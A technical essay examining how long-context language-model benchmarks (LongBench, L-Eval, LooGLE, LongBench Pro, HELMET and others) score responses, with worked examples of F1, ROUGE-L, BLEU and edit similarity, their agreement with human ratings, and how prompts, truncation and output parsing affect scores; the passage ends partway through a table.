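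When LooGLE v2 appeared in October 2025, GPT-4.1 had the highest average score of the ten models in the main comparison, at 59.2 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini came second with 43.23 percent. The comparison did not include GPT-5, a stronger model that OpenAI had released in August.

Averages like these also hide a lot of guessing. In one four-option task, the model must work out how functions in a program call one another. Five of the six smaller models scored between 23 and 29 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 33.24 percent, which is what a model would get by solving about 11 percent of the questions and guessing the rest. For o3-mini, which scored 42.29 percent, the equivalent figure is about 23 percent.

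Models can also still fail because of the form of their answers. He and colleagues tested Finance-Llama3-8B, a model specialized for finance, and it scored zero on all three finance tasks. One of the tasks is to pick a company from a short numbered list, where guessing should sometimes succeed. The general model Llama-3.1-8B scored 21 on that task and 65 on calculating ratios. The specialized model probably scored zero because the program didn't accept the form of its answers, not because it knew nothing about finance.

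*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than the original LongBench, has 1,500 items in English and Chinese, with inputs of about 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. It covers 25 kinds of task and uses a scoring rule suited to each. Multiple-choice answers still get one point or none, while lists of items found in the text are scored with F1, which measures overlap.

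For ordering tasks, the score is the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. One item shuffles the nine parts of an article, which form 36 pairs. A model that swaps two neighboring parts and gets everything else right scores 35 out of 36, or about 97 percent. Under exact match it would score zero. Rules like this measure partial success while keeping most of the advantages of closed answers.

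Gemini 2.5 Pro led the 46 models with 73.42, ahead of GPT-5 with 72.61 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 69.87. Input length hardly affected Gemini, which scored 74.5 on the shortest inputs and 71.77 on the longest. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best models no longer have difficulty reading a long text but still have difficulty reasoning about it. A random check of 300 items found that 97.3 percent had fully correct reference answers, so the highest meaningful score is somewhat below 100.

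Closed scoring doesn't remove every source of bias. Five models drafted the questions and reference answers, which people then checked and edited. Those models took five of the top six places, including the top three. They may have had an advantage if models do better on questions of the kind they write. But they may also have been the strongest models, and Chen and colleagues favored questions that at least one of the five got wrong, which would lower their scores.

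OpenAI published two synthetic tests of this kind in April 2025. One of them, MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), consists of long invented conversations in which a user requests many pieces of writing and repeats some requests, such as one for a poem about tapirs. The final message asks for a specific piece, such as the second poem about tapirs, and the model has to reproduce it word for word. A program measures how closely the response matches the original.

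In GraphWalks, the input is a long list of connections between points with random names. The model has to list every point a certain number of steps from a given one, or every point with a connection leading to it. The score depends on how much the model's list overlaps with the correct one. Neither test requires a grader. Programs generate the inputs, so developers can make them as long as they like.

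The LooGLE v2 and LongBench Pro scores all come from models released by the end of 2025, so they are a poor guide to how hard the two suites are for late-2026 models.

### What "pick one" leaves out

These suites solve much of the problem they were built for. A model that chooses the right case from a large collection more often than another model is probably better at using the collection, and the scoring doesn't depend on how the answer is worded. Such scores measure comprehension more reliably than scores that compare words.

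But LongAlign's first criticism still applies to this design. Although the documents and questions in LongBench v2 vary widely, the instruction is always to choose one of four options. A model that had learned to follow only that instruction could score 100 percent and still write a numbered outline when asked for a rap.

L-Eval offers some evidence that a model can get worse at answering open-ended questions without scoring lower on closed-ended tasks. An and colleagues extended the context window of Llama2-7b-chat from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens by changing how it encodes positions, without further training. Its average on the closed-ended tasks rose slightly, from 33.12 to 33.74. On 96 open-ended questions, however, its win rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 40.1 to 22.13 percent.

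The exam scores of models extended in these ways showed no harm, but people who read the models' responses found that they tended to get lost in long inputs and failed to follow the instruction. An and colleagues suggest that training data contains many exam-style questions, so models can still answer those even when they can no longer handle less familiar requests.

Part of the drop on open-ended tasks may come from worse comprehension, because their inputs are generally longer. The pattern also didn't hold for the 13-billion-parameter version of the same model, which got worse on both kinds of task after the extension. Still, the results show that a steady score on closed questions doesn't guarantee that a model still does what people ask.

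The newer suites contain more detailed instructions, but their scoring rarely checks whether a model follows them. In one LooGLE v2 question, the model must give Eli Lilly's 2020 quick ratio, a measure of whether a company can pay its short-term debts, rounded to two decimal places. The reference answer is 1.08, but a model that answers 1.1 gets full credit because the scoring has a 5 percent tolerance. Ignoring the number of decimal places is sensible for a test of financial analysis.

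LongBench Pro has the clearest example of instructions that the score doesn't check directly. One sample request limits a summary of several chapters of a novel to 100 words, and another limits a summary of a single episode to 200. A program could check either limit by counting words, but the score instead combines similarity of meaning with ROUGE-L, an overlap score, each measured against the closest of three reference summaries. A 150-word summary breaks the first limit but loses credit only if the extra words make it less similar to a reference.

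The suite also has a category called "Consistency & Compliance Checking", which covers whether documents comply with rules. In one item, the model reads a company's privacy policy and an article, and lists the policy terms that the article violates. Recognizing a broken rule is a different skill from following one, so a model could list every violated term correctly and still exceed a word limit in its next response.

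MRCR comes closest to scoring compliance. The model must also begin its response with a particular string of random characters given in the final message, and a response without that string scores zero, however accurately it reproduces the poem. But every item has the same constraint, and the result is again a single number, which doesn't distinguish a model that found the right poem but forgot the string from one that found nothing.

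## Word-overlap scores: F1, ROUGE-L and BLEU

Exact match doesn't work when there are several ways to word a correct answer, as there are for many questions about a document and for every summary. For such tasks, all three suites use overlap scores, which are the main target of LongAlign's second criticism. These scores take little compute and give the same result every time, but they compare wording, and texts with similar wording can differ in meaning.

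### Token F1

The simplest formula, token F1, counts shared words in any order. ("Token" here means a whole word, not the word pieces that a language model reads.) The scoring program usually puts both texts in lower case and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Let *r* be the number of words left in the response, *g* the number in the reference answer, and *m* the number they share. Precision is the share of the response's words that match, *m*/*r*, and recall is the share of the reference's words that match, *m*/*g*. F1 is their harmonic mean:

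$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{r+g}$$

One LooGLE question asks whom a man named Picardo worked with on preserving and restoring buildings. Suppose the reference answer is just the name, "Fernando Chueca Goitia", and a model responds "He collaborated with the Spanish architect Fernando Chueca Goitia". Not counting "the", three of the eight words in this correct response match. Precision is 3/8, recall is 1, and F1 is 6/11, or 0.55. Another model responds "Fernando Chueca Moreno", which is the wrong name but scores higher. Two of its three words match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3, or 0.67.

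Extra words lower the score even when the information they add is true. A response that contains the whole reference answer plus *k* other words scores 2*g*/(2*g* + *k*), where *g* is the number of words in the reference. With a three-word reference, six extra words reduce the score to 0.5 and 24 reduce it to 0.2. Every word also counts equally, although only the surname determines whether this answer is right.

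Word order does not affect F1. In one L-Eval question, about why a character called Mary paid a debt for Ann's family, the reference answer is "Mary was in love with Ann." The response "Ann was in love with Mary" contains the same six words and gets a perfect F1 score.

### ROUGE-L, BLEU and edit similarity

ROUGE-L does take order into account. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that series has ℓ words, precision is ℓ/*r*, recall is ℓ/*g*, and their harmonic mean is

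$$\mathrm{ROUGE\text{-}L} = \frac{2\ell}{r+g}$$

For Mary and Ann, the series is "was in love with", so the reversed answer scores 8/12, or 0.67, which is below 1 but still higher than it deserves.

BLEU comes from machine translation and measures precision on sequences of words. Let *p*ₙ be the share of the response's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these shares for sequences of up to *N* words, then applies a brevity penalty, BP, to responses shorter than the reference:

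$$\mathrm{BLEU\text{-}}N = \mathrm{BP}\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_N\right)^{1/N},\qquad \mathrm{BP}=\min\left(1,\;e^{\,1-g/r}\right)$$

BLEU-1 counts only single-word matches, while BLEU-4 counts matching sequences of one to four words. If no four-word sequence matches, BLEU-4 is zero, no matter how many single words match.

LooGLE's reference answer to the Picardo question is a full sentence, "He collaborated with Spanish architect and architectural historian Fernando Chueca Goitia." The next table shows scores for four responses, first against the bare name and then against this sentence.

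| Response | Correct? | F1 against the name | ROUGE-L against the sentence | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando Chueca Goitia | Yes | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0 |
| He collaborated with the Spanish architect Fernando Chueca Goitia | Yes | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Fernando Chueca Moreno | No | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0 |
| He collaborated with Spanish architect and architectural historian Fernando Chueca Moreno | No | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

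When the reference is the full sentence, a wrong answer gets the best score in every column. The bare name, which is probably what most people would want, scores close to zero on BLEU-1 because of the brevity penalty. The second response scores zero on BLEU-4 because an added "the" and a missing "and architectural historian" leave it with no four-word sequence in common with the reference. A correct answer's score therefore depends heavily on whether the reference is a phrase or a sentence.

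Edit similarity compares characters instead of words, which makes sense for code. The Levenshtein distance *d* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A common form of the score divides it by the length of the longer text:

$$\mathrm{ES} = 1-\frac{d}{\max(\text{length of response},\ \text{length of reference})}$$

If the reference is `return total / count` and a model writes `return total * count`, one character in 20 differs, so the score is 0.95 even though the program gives the wrong result.

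### Where the suites use these scores

| Score | LongBench | L-Eval | LooGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | Seven question-answering datasets, plus TriviaQA (1,550 items) | Six question-answering tasks (764) | Not used |
| ROUGE-L | Five summary datasets and the Chinese search questions of DuReader (1,200) | Seven summary and writing tasks (386) | All questions and paper summaries (3,568) |
| BLEU | Not used | Not used | The same 3,568 items |
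| Edit similarity | Two code-completion datasets (1,000) | Not used | Not used |

LongBench uses word-overlap scores for 79 percent of its items, LooGLE for 55 percent and L-Eval for 52 percent. LooGLE also reports other versions of ROUGE, along with METEOR, which can match related forms of a word, and BERTScore, which uses a small language model to compare the meanings of words.

L-Eval and LooGLE supplement these scores with GPT-4 grading of responses, whereas LongBench scores responses entirely by formula. LongAlign's second criticism therefore applies most directly to LongBench.

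### L-Eval's comparison with human judgment

An and colleagues tested whether overlap scores agree with people. They took 85 open-ended questions on 12 long documents and collected responses from seven models:

- Claude-100k
- GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window, and the same model with 4,000
- the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama2-chat
- Vicuna1.5-7b-16k and LongChat-7b-16k, two open models with extended windows

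Three doctoral students who worked on long-context models rated every response from 1 (no help in answering the question) to 5 (close to human quality or better). This gave each model 255 ratings.

Each model answered every question twice, first with the ordinary request and then with one that also stated the number of words in the reference answer, as in "We need a 50-word summary". An and colleagues introduced this method, which they call length-instruction-enhanced evaluation, because models tended to write answers much longer than the reference.

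To compare a score with the human ratings, they used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Take every possible pair of models. Let *C* be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and *D* the number that they put in opposite orders. With *n* models and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, exactly opposite ones −1, and unrelated ones about 0. Seven models form 21 pairs.

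An and colleagues report that stating the length raised ROUGE-L's tau from 0.5 to 0.8. They conclude that without a stated length, every automatic metric except GPT-4 grading "fail[s] to correlate" with human judgment. Their results table supports a weaker conclusion. Tau calculated from its averages rises from 0.71 to 0.81 for ROUGE-L and from 0.52 to 0.81 for F1. The reported starting value of 0.5 is much closer to the F1 value than to the ROUGE-L value.

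Without the length instruction, ROUGE-L put three of the 21 pairs of models in the wrong order, and F1 did so for five. With the instruction, each metric put two pairs in the wrong order. ROUGE-L therefore improved by just one pair, and some pairs were nearly tied in the students' ratings. Without the instruction, for instance, the students' average ratings were 1.86 for Llama2-7b-chat and 1.84 for Vicuna.

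Seven models are enough to show that overlap scores are not pure noise, since a random ranking would reach a tau of 0.71 or more only about 1.5 percent of the time, and 0.52 or more about 7 percent of the time. But seven models are far too few to show how much better one scoring method is than another. The models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high tau easier to get. Tau here compares only the models' averages, so it doesn't show whether the better of two responses to the same question tends to score higher.

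Even with the length instruction, F1 and ROUGE-L both misranked one pair of models that the students had rated clearly differently. Both metrics placed GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k above Claude, although the students gave Claude an average of 4.04 on a five-point scale and GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k 3.58.

### What a stated length changes

The effect was much larger on individual scores than on rankings. Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, has very short reference answers, such as "April 25, 2018" for the start date of a television season. The table shows four models' results on L-Eval's version, without and then with the length instruction. The win rate is against GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, with GPT-4 as the judge.

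| Model | F1 | Average words beyond the reference | GPT-4 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-100k | 9.84 → 57.76 | 135 → 1 | 56.19 → 51.00 |
| ChatGLM2-32k | 31.45 → 37.94 | 3 → −1 | 33.71 → 33.71 |
| LongChat-7b-16k | 8.83 → 20.21 | 105 → 37 | 32.33 → 35.00 |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 8.29 → 35.43 | 90 → 6 | 38.99 → 41.07 |

With the length instruction, Claude's F1 rose almost sixfold while its win rate fell by about five points. Claude presumably had the right answer most of the time in both conditions, but without the instruction it surrounded the answer with explanation. A three-word answer followed by 135 other words can have an F1 of at most about 4 out of 100. Without the instruction, ChatGLM2-32k's F1 was three times Claude's, although GPT-4 preferred Claude's responses far more often. With the instruction, Claude was well ahead on both measures.

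The fall in Claude's win rate is harder to interpret. The shorter answers may have lost some useful explanation, or GPT-4 may have rated the longer ones higher because of their length, as model graders tend to do. But on the hotel-review summaries, the same instruction raised Claude's win rate from 45.65 to 61.40 percent.

In the human study, students gave all seven models higher average ratings when the prompt stated a length for the response. Claude's top ratings rose from 29 to 120 out of 255. The rating guide listed excessive length as a possible minor flaw, which could explain some of the increase. But many responses moved up from the lowest rating, which was for responses that gave no help at all, so the instruction seems to have improved the responses themselves as well as making them easier to score.

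Requesting a specific length is an instruction, so An and colleagues had added a small test of instruction following to every open-ended task, and their column of length differences records the result. On the meeting summaries, ChatGLM2-32k went from 287 words too long without a requested length to 9 words too long with one, so it evidently responded to the request. LongChat-7b-16k went from 40 words too long to 70. An and colleagues suspect that long inputs make it harder for weaker models to understand instructions and therefore to match the requested length.

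L-Eval does not turn this column into a score. That would require the share of responses within, say, 10 percent of the requested length, which can't be calculated from an average difference because a response 50 words too long and another 50 words too short average out to zero. F1 and ROUGE-L fall when a model ignores the requested length, but they also fall when it gets the facts wrong, so a low score could have either cause.

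The method also gives the model information that a real user wouldn't have. Someone asking when a season started doesn't know that the stored answer has three words, and a request for a three-word answer suggests that a date or a name is enough. This matters less for summaries, since people do ask for one page or 200 words.

### A reversed ranking in LooGLE

LooGLE's question-answering prompts did not specify an answer length, and its results for the 1,951 short questions show how this can affect scores. LooGLE compared two versions of GPT-4 with different context windows, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, four open models, and LlamaIndex, which retrieves relevant passages and gives them to an older OpenAI model. The four strongest systems scored as follows.

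| System | ROUGE-L | BLEU-1 | Answers GPT-4 accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4-8k | 65.77 | 27.35 | 53.99 |
| GPT4-32k | 60.75 | 24.61 | 71.52 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 60.66 | 22.67 | 66.82 |
| LlamaIndex | 57.08 | 33.37 | 59.61 |

GPT4-8k scores five points higher than GPT4-32k on ROUGE-L but more than 17 points lower when GPT-4 grades the answers. GPT4-8k also scores higher on LooGLE's other five overlap and similarity metrics, including BERTScore. Across these four systems, the tau between ROUGE-L and the GPT-4 grades is 0, and for BLEU-1 it is −0.33. Adding the four open models raises ROUGE-L's tau to 0.64, because all four score far below the other systems by both methods. The same effect may well have made overlap scores look more reliable in L-Eval's experiment.

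GPT-4's judgment is probably more accurate here. GPT4-8k saw at most 8,000 tokens of articles that average 21,000, so it must often have lacked the passage with the answer. GPT4-32k also scored higher on the names task, which uses exact match and no grader, by 70.5 to 66.03.

Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to GPT4-32k's longer outputs. This is plausible but can't fully explain it, because GPT4-8k's own score is surprisingly high. Even if every answer that GPT-4 accepted had scored 100 on ROUGE-L, the rejected ones would need to average about 26 for the overall score to reach 65.77. Either ROUGE-L gave wrong answers substantial credit for their wording, or GPT-4 rejected many correct answers.

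Some of this credit may come from refusals. On the hand-written questions, GPT4-8k often replied that the text did not provide the information. A reply like "The text does not provide information on who Picardo collaborated with" contains no answer, but it scores 0.18 on ROUGE-L because it shares "collaborated with" with the reference sentence.

The ranking did not reverse on the hand-written questions, where GPT4-32k led GPT4-8k on both ROUGE-L (24.04 to 21.69) and GPT-4's grades (54.09 to 42.12). BERTScore did worse than the word-overlap scores there. ChatGLM2-6B-32k got the highest BERTScore, though GPT-4 accepted only 11.5 percent of its answers, so comparing the meanings of individual words does not necessarily solve the problem.

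### The case for overlap scores

Bai and colleagues warn in the LongBench paper that F1 and ROUGE-L may not accurately reflect the quality of a response and may underestimate models that usually write longer responses. They used these metrics anyway to keep costs down, and they point out that model graders are biased too. This is a reasonable choice for a suite of 4,750 items that anyone should be able to run.

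If one model answers the same questions with and without the document, and its style stays the same, a change in F1 mostly reflects a change in content. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k's score on MultiFieldQA more than tripled when it was given the documents, a large enough gain to show that they helped, even without a grader. Comparing scores between models from different companies is riskier, because the models may differ in style as much as in ability.

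LongBench reduces that risk by prompting models for short answers. The HotpotQA prompt, for example, includes an instruction to give only the answer and no other words. A model that adds an explanation breaks this instruction, so the drop in F1 is partly deserved. But the size of the drop doesn't reflect how serious the failure is. In the Picardo example, ignoring such an instruction lowers F1 by 0.45, while naming the wrong person lowers it by 0.33.

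Some evidence supports using edit similarity to score code. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic scores for generated text, describes a study of harmful code in which edit distance and exact match agreed best with human evaluation, while BLEU-4 and a four-word version of ROUGE did badly. The review also reports that studies of automatic scores have often found no correlation or inconsistent correlations with human judgment. In 2008, researchers found only a low correlation between ROUGE and human ratings of meeting summaries, a task that LongBench and L-Eval later scored with ROUGE.

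### Summaries, where the scores barely differ

The main problem with word-overlap scores for long responses is that good and bad responses score nearly the same. On LongBench's news summaries, seven of the eight models scored between 25.2 and 27.2 on ROUGE-L, while the same seven ranged from 3 to 77 on English passage retrieval. Bai and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-L and edit similarity may not be sensitive enough to separate strong models from weak ones.

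L-Eval has a similar result. On its four plain summary tasks, Llama2-13b-chat, which could read only 4,000 tokens, averaged 25.1 across three versions of ROUGE, while GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k averaged 24.5. The tasks have only 50 items in total, so the difference means little, but the scores don't show the gap that human raters saw between the two models on open-ended questions in general.

Similar scores could mean that the summaries were about equally good. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a later long-context benchmark, could check this because it scored the same summaries with both ROUGE-L and GPT-4o. GPT-4o split the reference summary into separate claims and checked how many of them the model's summary supported. It also checked how many sentences in the model's summary the reference supported. The GPT-4o score is the F1 of these two shares, or zero if the model's summary is incoherent.

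The table gives results for four models of 2024 with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Legal cases: ROUGE-L | Legal cases: claims | Novels: ROUGE-L | Novels: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.1 | 58.3 | 17.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 23.8 | 53.5 | 17.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 38.8 | 17.3 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.0 | 15.1 | 16.4 | 3.1 |

On the novels, a model with one billion parameters scored within a point of GPT-4o on ROUGE-L, although the smaller model's summaries contained almost none of the right claims. A fluent summary of the wrong events still shares many common words with the reference, often in the same order. When GPT-4o received 128,000 tokens of a novel instead of 8,000, its claim score rose from 13.6 to 32.9, but its ROUGE-L score rose only from 15.9 to 17.0.

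ROUGE-L did drop when a model broke down completely. As the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, one Mistral model's ROUGE-L score on the legal cases fell from 21.9 to 15.6, and its claim score from 33.3 to 10.0.

On the novel summaries, Yen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's checks for the claim scores agreed closely with people's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 for precision and 0.76 for recall. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. This shows that GPT-4o can judge whether one text supports a claim in another, but not that people prefer the summaries with the highest claim scores, which is the question LongAlign raised.

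Yen and colleagues kept an F1 version of ROUGE for questions about novels, where the answers are mostly names, and adopted L-Eval's length instructions for summaries. *Systematic Evaluation of Optimization Techniques for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) relies more on overlap, still using token F1 for questions and ROUGE-L for summaries.

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a recent paper on short answers, also gives overlap a limited role. It asks models for lists of three to ten facts, mostly from memory rather than from a long document. A program splits each list into its elements and uses word overlap to pair each element with the most similar one in the reference. A model grader then decides whether the two match. The paper also reports a score from overlap alone, which it describes as cheaper but less able to tell models apart. Overlap fails, for example, on variants of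 a name. "NE Patriots" shares only one word with "New England Patriots" and gets an F1 of 0.4.

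## Prompts, truncation and output parsing

An overlap score compares the reference answer with the text that reaches the scoring formula. Before that, the evaluation program builds a prompt, shortens it if necessary, limits the length of the response and sometimes discards part of the response. These steps determine how much of its score a model loses by failing to follow the instruction, from none to all of it.

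### One quiz question in LongBench

LongBench's version of TriviaQA, a dataset of quiz questions, can involve all of these steps. Each of its 200 items has 2 to 24 solved examples, followed by a passage and a question for the model to answer. Suppose the question is "Who was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes?" and the reference answer is "Marie Curie".

The prompt tells the model to answer from the passage and adds: "Only give me the answer and do not output any other words." In most question-answering tasks, Bai and colleagues put the instruction both before and after the long text so that models would fully understand the task. In TriviaQA, the instruction appears only at the start, often thousands of words before the question. The solved examples make up for this by showing what an answer looks like, so a model can copy their form without using the instruction and lose no credit.

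If the prompt is too long for the model, the program cuts out the middle. For a prompt *S* of *L* tokens and a context window of *M*, it keeps the first and last *M*/2 tokens:

$$S_{1:L}\;\rightarrow\;\left[\,S_{1:M/2}\,;\;S_{L-M/2+1:L}\,\right]$$

The instruction and the question are usually at the two ends of the prompt, so cutting the middle leaves both intact. If a model then ignores the instruction, truncation isn't the reason. The guide to the LongBench code says that this method had the least impact on performance in experiments, but gives no figures.

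The effect of cutting the middle of a prompt depends on what the middle contains. In TriviaQA, it is mostly solved examples. Llama2-7B-chat, which has a window of about 4,000 tokens, scored 81.9 on inputs under 4,000 words and 83.4 on those over 8,000. In HotpotQA, the middle may contain the evidence, and the same model's score fell from 36.8 to 24.4 between the same length ranges. If the window holds a third of the prompt, any one passage is kept about one time in three, and both passages needed for a question are kept about one time in nine. Truncation explains only part of the drop, since GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, which lost much less text, also fell from 64.6 to 50.9.

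The next step is chat formatting, which puts the special markers that chat models expect around the user's request. These markers tend to produce a conversational reply. Bai and colleagues left them out for code completion and for tasks with solved examples, where they wanted the model to continue a text rather than converse. This helps a model that would otherwise break the instruction by opening with a polite remark. It may also hurt performance, since An and colleagues warn that Llama2-chat gets significantly worse without its markers. Neither group published scores both with and without the markers.

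LOOM-Scope, a toolkit that can run LongBench, now lets users turn off the chat format for chosen tasks or for all of them. According to the guide to LongBench's own code, users are also welcome to change the prompts and output limits. Two LongBench scores for the same model may therefore come from different prompts.

The program generates responses by greedy decoding, which always picks the token to which the model assigns the highest probability. This makes the results reproducible, but it can also exaggerate a slight tendency. Suppose a model gives a 51 percent probability to starting with "The", as in a full sentence, and 49 percent to starting with "Marie". Under greedy decoding, it always writes the full sentence. If it has the same slight tendency on other questions, it will break the instruction nearly every time.

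The program stops the model after 32 tokens, or about 24 English words. This limits the penalty for padding after the answer. A 24-word response that includes "Marie Curie" has an F1 of 0.15, compared with 0.04 for a 100-word one. But a model that explains first may be cut off before it names the person, and then it scores zero. Models that write out their reasoning before answering, as many now do, would need a higher limit or a separate one for the reasoning.

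An output limit can even penalize a model for following the prompt. Two of LongBench's summary tasks require a one-page summary, but the program stops the model after 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words, which is often less than a full single-spaced page.

Finally, for tasks with solved examples, the program keeps only the first line of the response. For code completion, it keeps the first line that isn't a comment. The next table shows how the first-line rule would affect five possible responses to the Nobel Prize question.

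| Response | Follows the instruction? | Text that the program scores | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | Yes | Marie Curie | 1.00 |
| "Marie Curie", then an invented passage and question on new lines | No | Marie Curie | 1.00 |
| The first person to win two Nobel Prizes was Marie Curie. | No | The whole sentence | 0.33 |
| "Here is the answer:", then "Marie Curie" on a new line | No | Here is the answer: | 0 |
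| Pierre Curie | Yes | Pierre Curie | 0.50 |

Three of these responses name the right person but break the same instruction, and their scores range from 0 to 1. The wrong answer scores higher than two of them. HotpotQA has the same instruction but no first-line rule, so a response with "Here is the answer:" before a correct two-word name would score 0.57 there instead of 0.

The rule exists because weaker models often keep writing after they answer. One LooGLE question is where the architect José Luis Picardo was born and raised. LongLLaMa-3B, an open model, correctly gave his birthplace as Jerez de la Frontera, then invented questions about his wives, up to the fifteenth. The full response scores about 0.04 ROUGE-L against LooGLE's reference answer, while the part before the invented questions scores 0.36.

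### Why a coupled score is not a measurement

For questions about research papers, LongBench's prompt tells the model to write "unanswerable" if the paper doesn't contain the answer. In that case, the response "The article does not mention this" is correct but scores zero, because it shares no words with "unanswerable".

On the Chinese meeting summaries, Llama2-7B-chat scored 0.2 on ROUGE-L, while the other seven models scored between 2.2 and 16.2. Its short context window can't fully explain the gap, because it scored 27.3 on long English government reports, close to GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k's 29.5. It may have written its summaries in English, which would share almost no text with a Chinese reference. The prompt is in Chinese but doesn't specify a language for the summary, so an English summary wouldn't clearly break an instruction. Either way, the 0.2 is very weak evidence of how well the model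 understood the meetings.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that performance on LongBench is "coupled with the models' instruction-following capabilities", and they consider this inevitable for tasks that resemble real-world use. One could take this as a reply to LongAlign's first criticism, because if a model that ignores instructions scores lower, then LongBench does test instruction following.

Instruction following is a confound here, meaning that it affects the score but isn't recorded separately. As with LooGLE's names in JSON, nobody can tell from a low HotpotQA score alone whether a model misread the passages or ignored the instruction.

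Separating the two causes would require a second score for each response, such as one computed after a person has picked out the answer, whatever its form. The gap between this score and the one from LongBench's rules would show how much the model lost through form alone.

Even that gap would cover very few instructions. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue use the same prompt, and most of the other question-answering tasks also ask for a brief answer. A developer could raise a model's scores on all of them by training it to answer briefly, without improving its reading or its ability to follow other kinds of instruction.

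### Invalid outputs in L-Eval

In their human evaluation on 85 open-ended questions, An and colleagues counted "invalid outputs" separately for inputs below and above 4,000 tokens. These were responses in which a model got lost in the input and didn't follow the instruction.

GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k produced very few invalid outputs on either shorter or longer inputs. The 16,000-token version of Llama2 produced far more on the longer inputs than on the shorter ones. This supports LongAlign's concern that a model may follow instructions on short inputs and fail on long ones.

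The comparison uses different questions below and above 4,000 tokens, so the longer ones may also be harder for reasons other than length. The category also combines getting lost in the text with failing to follow the instruction, and these can have different causes.

In the same study, a small change to the prompt, stating how many words to write, evidently helped Llama2-7b-chat far more than Vicuna1.5-7b-16k. Out of 255 ratings for each model, the number that were the lowest possible fell from 136 to 53 for Llama2-7b-chat, but only from 138 to 125 for Vicuna. Llama2-7b-chat received at most 4,000 tokens of each input, while Vicuna received up to 16,000.

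The larger versions of these models show how closed-ended scores can hide the problem. Both use Llama2-13B as their base model.

| | Vicuna1.5-13b-16k | Llama2-13b-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of input used | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Closed-ended average | 43.46 | 39.01 |
| Open-ended win rate, judged by GPT-4 (%) | 34.11 | 42.44 |
| Open-ended win rate, judged by GPT-3.5 (%) | 40.92 | 47.85 |
| Open-ended ROUGE-L | 19.69 | 24.07 |

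Vicuna's lead on the closed-ended tasks comes from the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and it was slightly behind on math problems and program output. On the open-ended tasks, Llama2-13b-chat scored higher by all three methods, although it received only a quarter as much text. GPT-4 judged only 96 questions, so the eight-point gap in its results is uncertain by several points, but a real difference is more likely because the other two methods agree.

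An and colleagues treat Llama2-13b-chat as the short-window version of Vicuna and conclude that extending the window helped on closed-ended tasks but not on open-ended ones. But the two models also had different chat training. Vicuna was trained on conversations that users had shared online, while Meta did the chat training for Llama2-13b-chat. Some of the gap may be due to this difference in training rather than long inputs.

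A cleaner comparison changes only the amount of text. LongChat-7b-16k had a win rate of 29.94 percent with 2,000 tokens of input and 33.68 percent with 16,000. The difference is small for 96 questions, but it suggests that more text doesn't always make an open model's responses worse. L-Eval's evidence that instruction following declines is therefore stronger for some models than for others.

### Putting events in order in LooGLE

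Of the three suites, only LooGLE reports how often models broke a formatting rule. The task was to put numbered events from a long document in chronological order. Li and colleagues converted the event numbers to Roman numerals, so a program could find them more easily in the response, and told the model to answer only in Roman numerals.

One question lists four of Picardo's projects:

1. restoration at Guadalupe
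2. restoration of the Casa de la Inquisición
3. conversion of the castle at Sigüenza
4. conversion of the castle at Puebla de Alcocer

The article dates these to 1963, 1965, 1964 and 1969, so the correct response is I, III, II, IV.

LooGLE measures the error in four ways, including the number of swaps needed to correct the order. The first measure in its results is location square deviation (LSD). If *a*ᵢ is the event number in place *i* of the reference and *b*ᵢ the number in that place of the response, then for *n* events

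$$\mathrm{LSD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)^2$$

Lower is better. For a model that leaves the events in the order of the question, I, II, III, IV, the calculation is

$$\mathrm{LSD} = \frac{(1-1)^2+(3-2)^2+(2-3)^2+(4-4)^2}{4} = 0.5$$

With four events, a random order scores 2.5 on average. A response that is empty, has the wrong number of elements or contains extra ones counts as non-standard and receives the worst score any order of the events could get.

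| Response | Mistake | LSD |
|---|---|---|
| I, III, II, IV | None | 0 |
| I, II, III, IV | Swaps the second and third events | 0.5 |
| III, I, II, IV | Swaps the first and second events | 2 |
| IV, II, III, I | Reverses the whole order | 5 |
| I, III, II | Leaves out the last event | 5 |

A model that omits one event but orders the rest correctly receives the same score as one that reverses the whole order. The formula also has a flaw unrelated to format, because its penalty for swapping two neighboring events depends on how the questioner numbered them. The penalty is 0.5 in one case and 2 in another. Comparing each event's position, instead of the number in each position, would give 0.5 both times.

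The results for five of the eight systems follow. The last column shows what the overall LSD should be under the worst-score rule.

| System | Non-standard responses (%) | LSD, standard responses only | LSD, all responses, as reported | LSD, all responses, as implied by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4-32k | 52.80 | 1.21 | 1.04 | about 2.9 |
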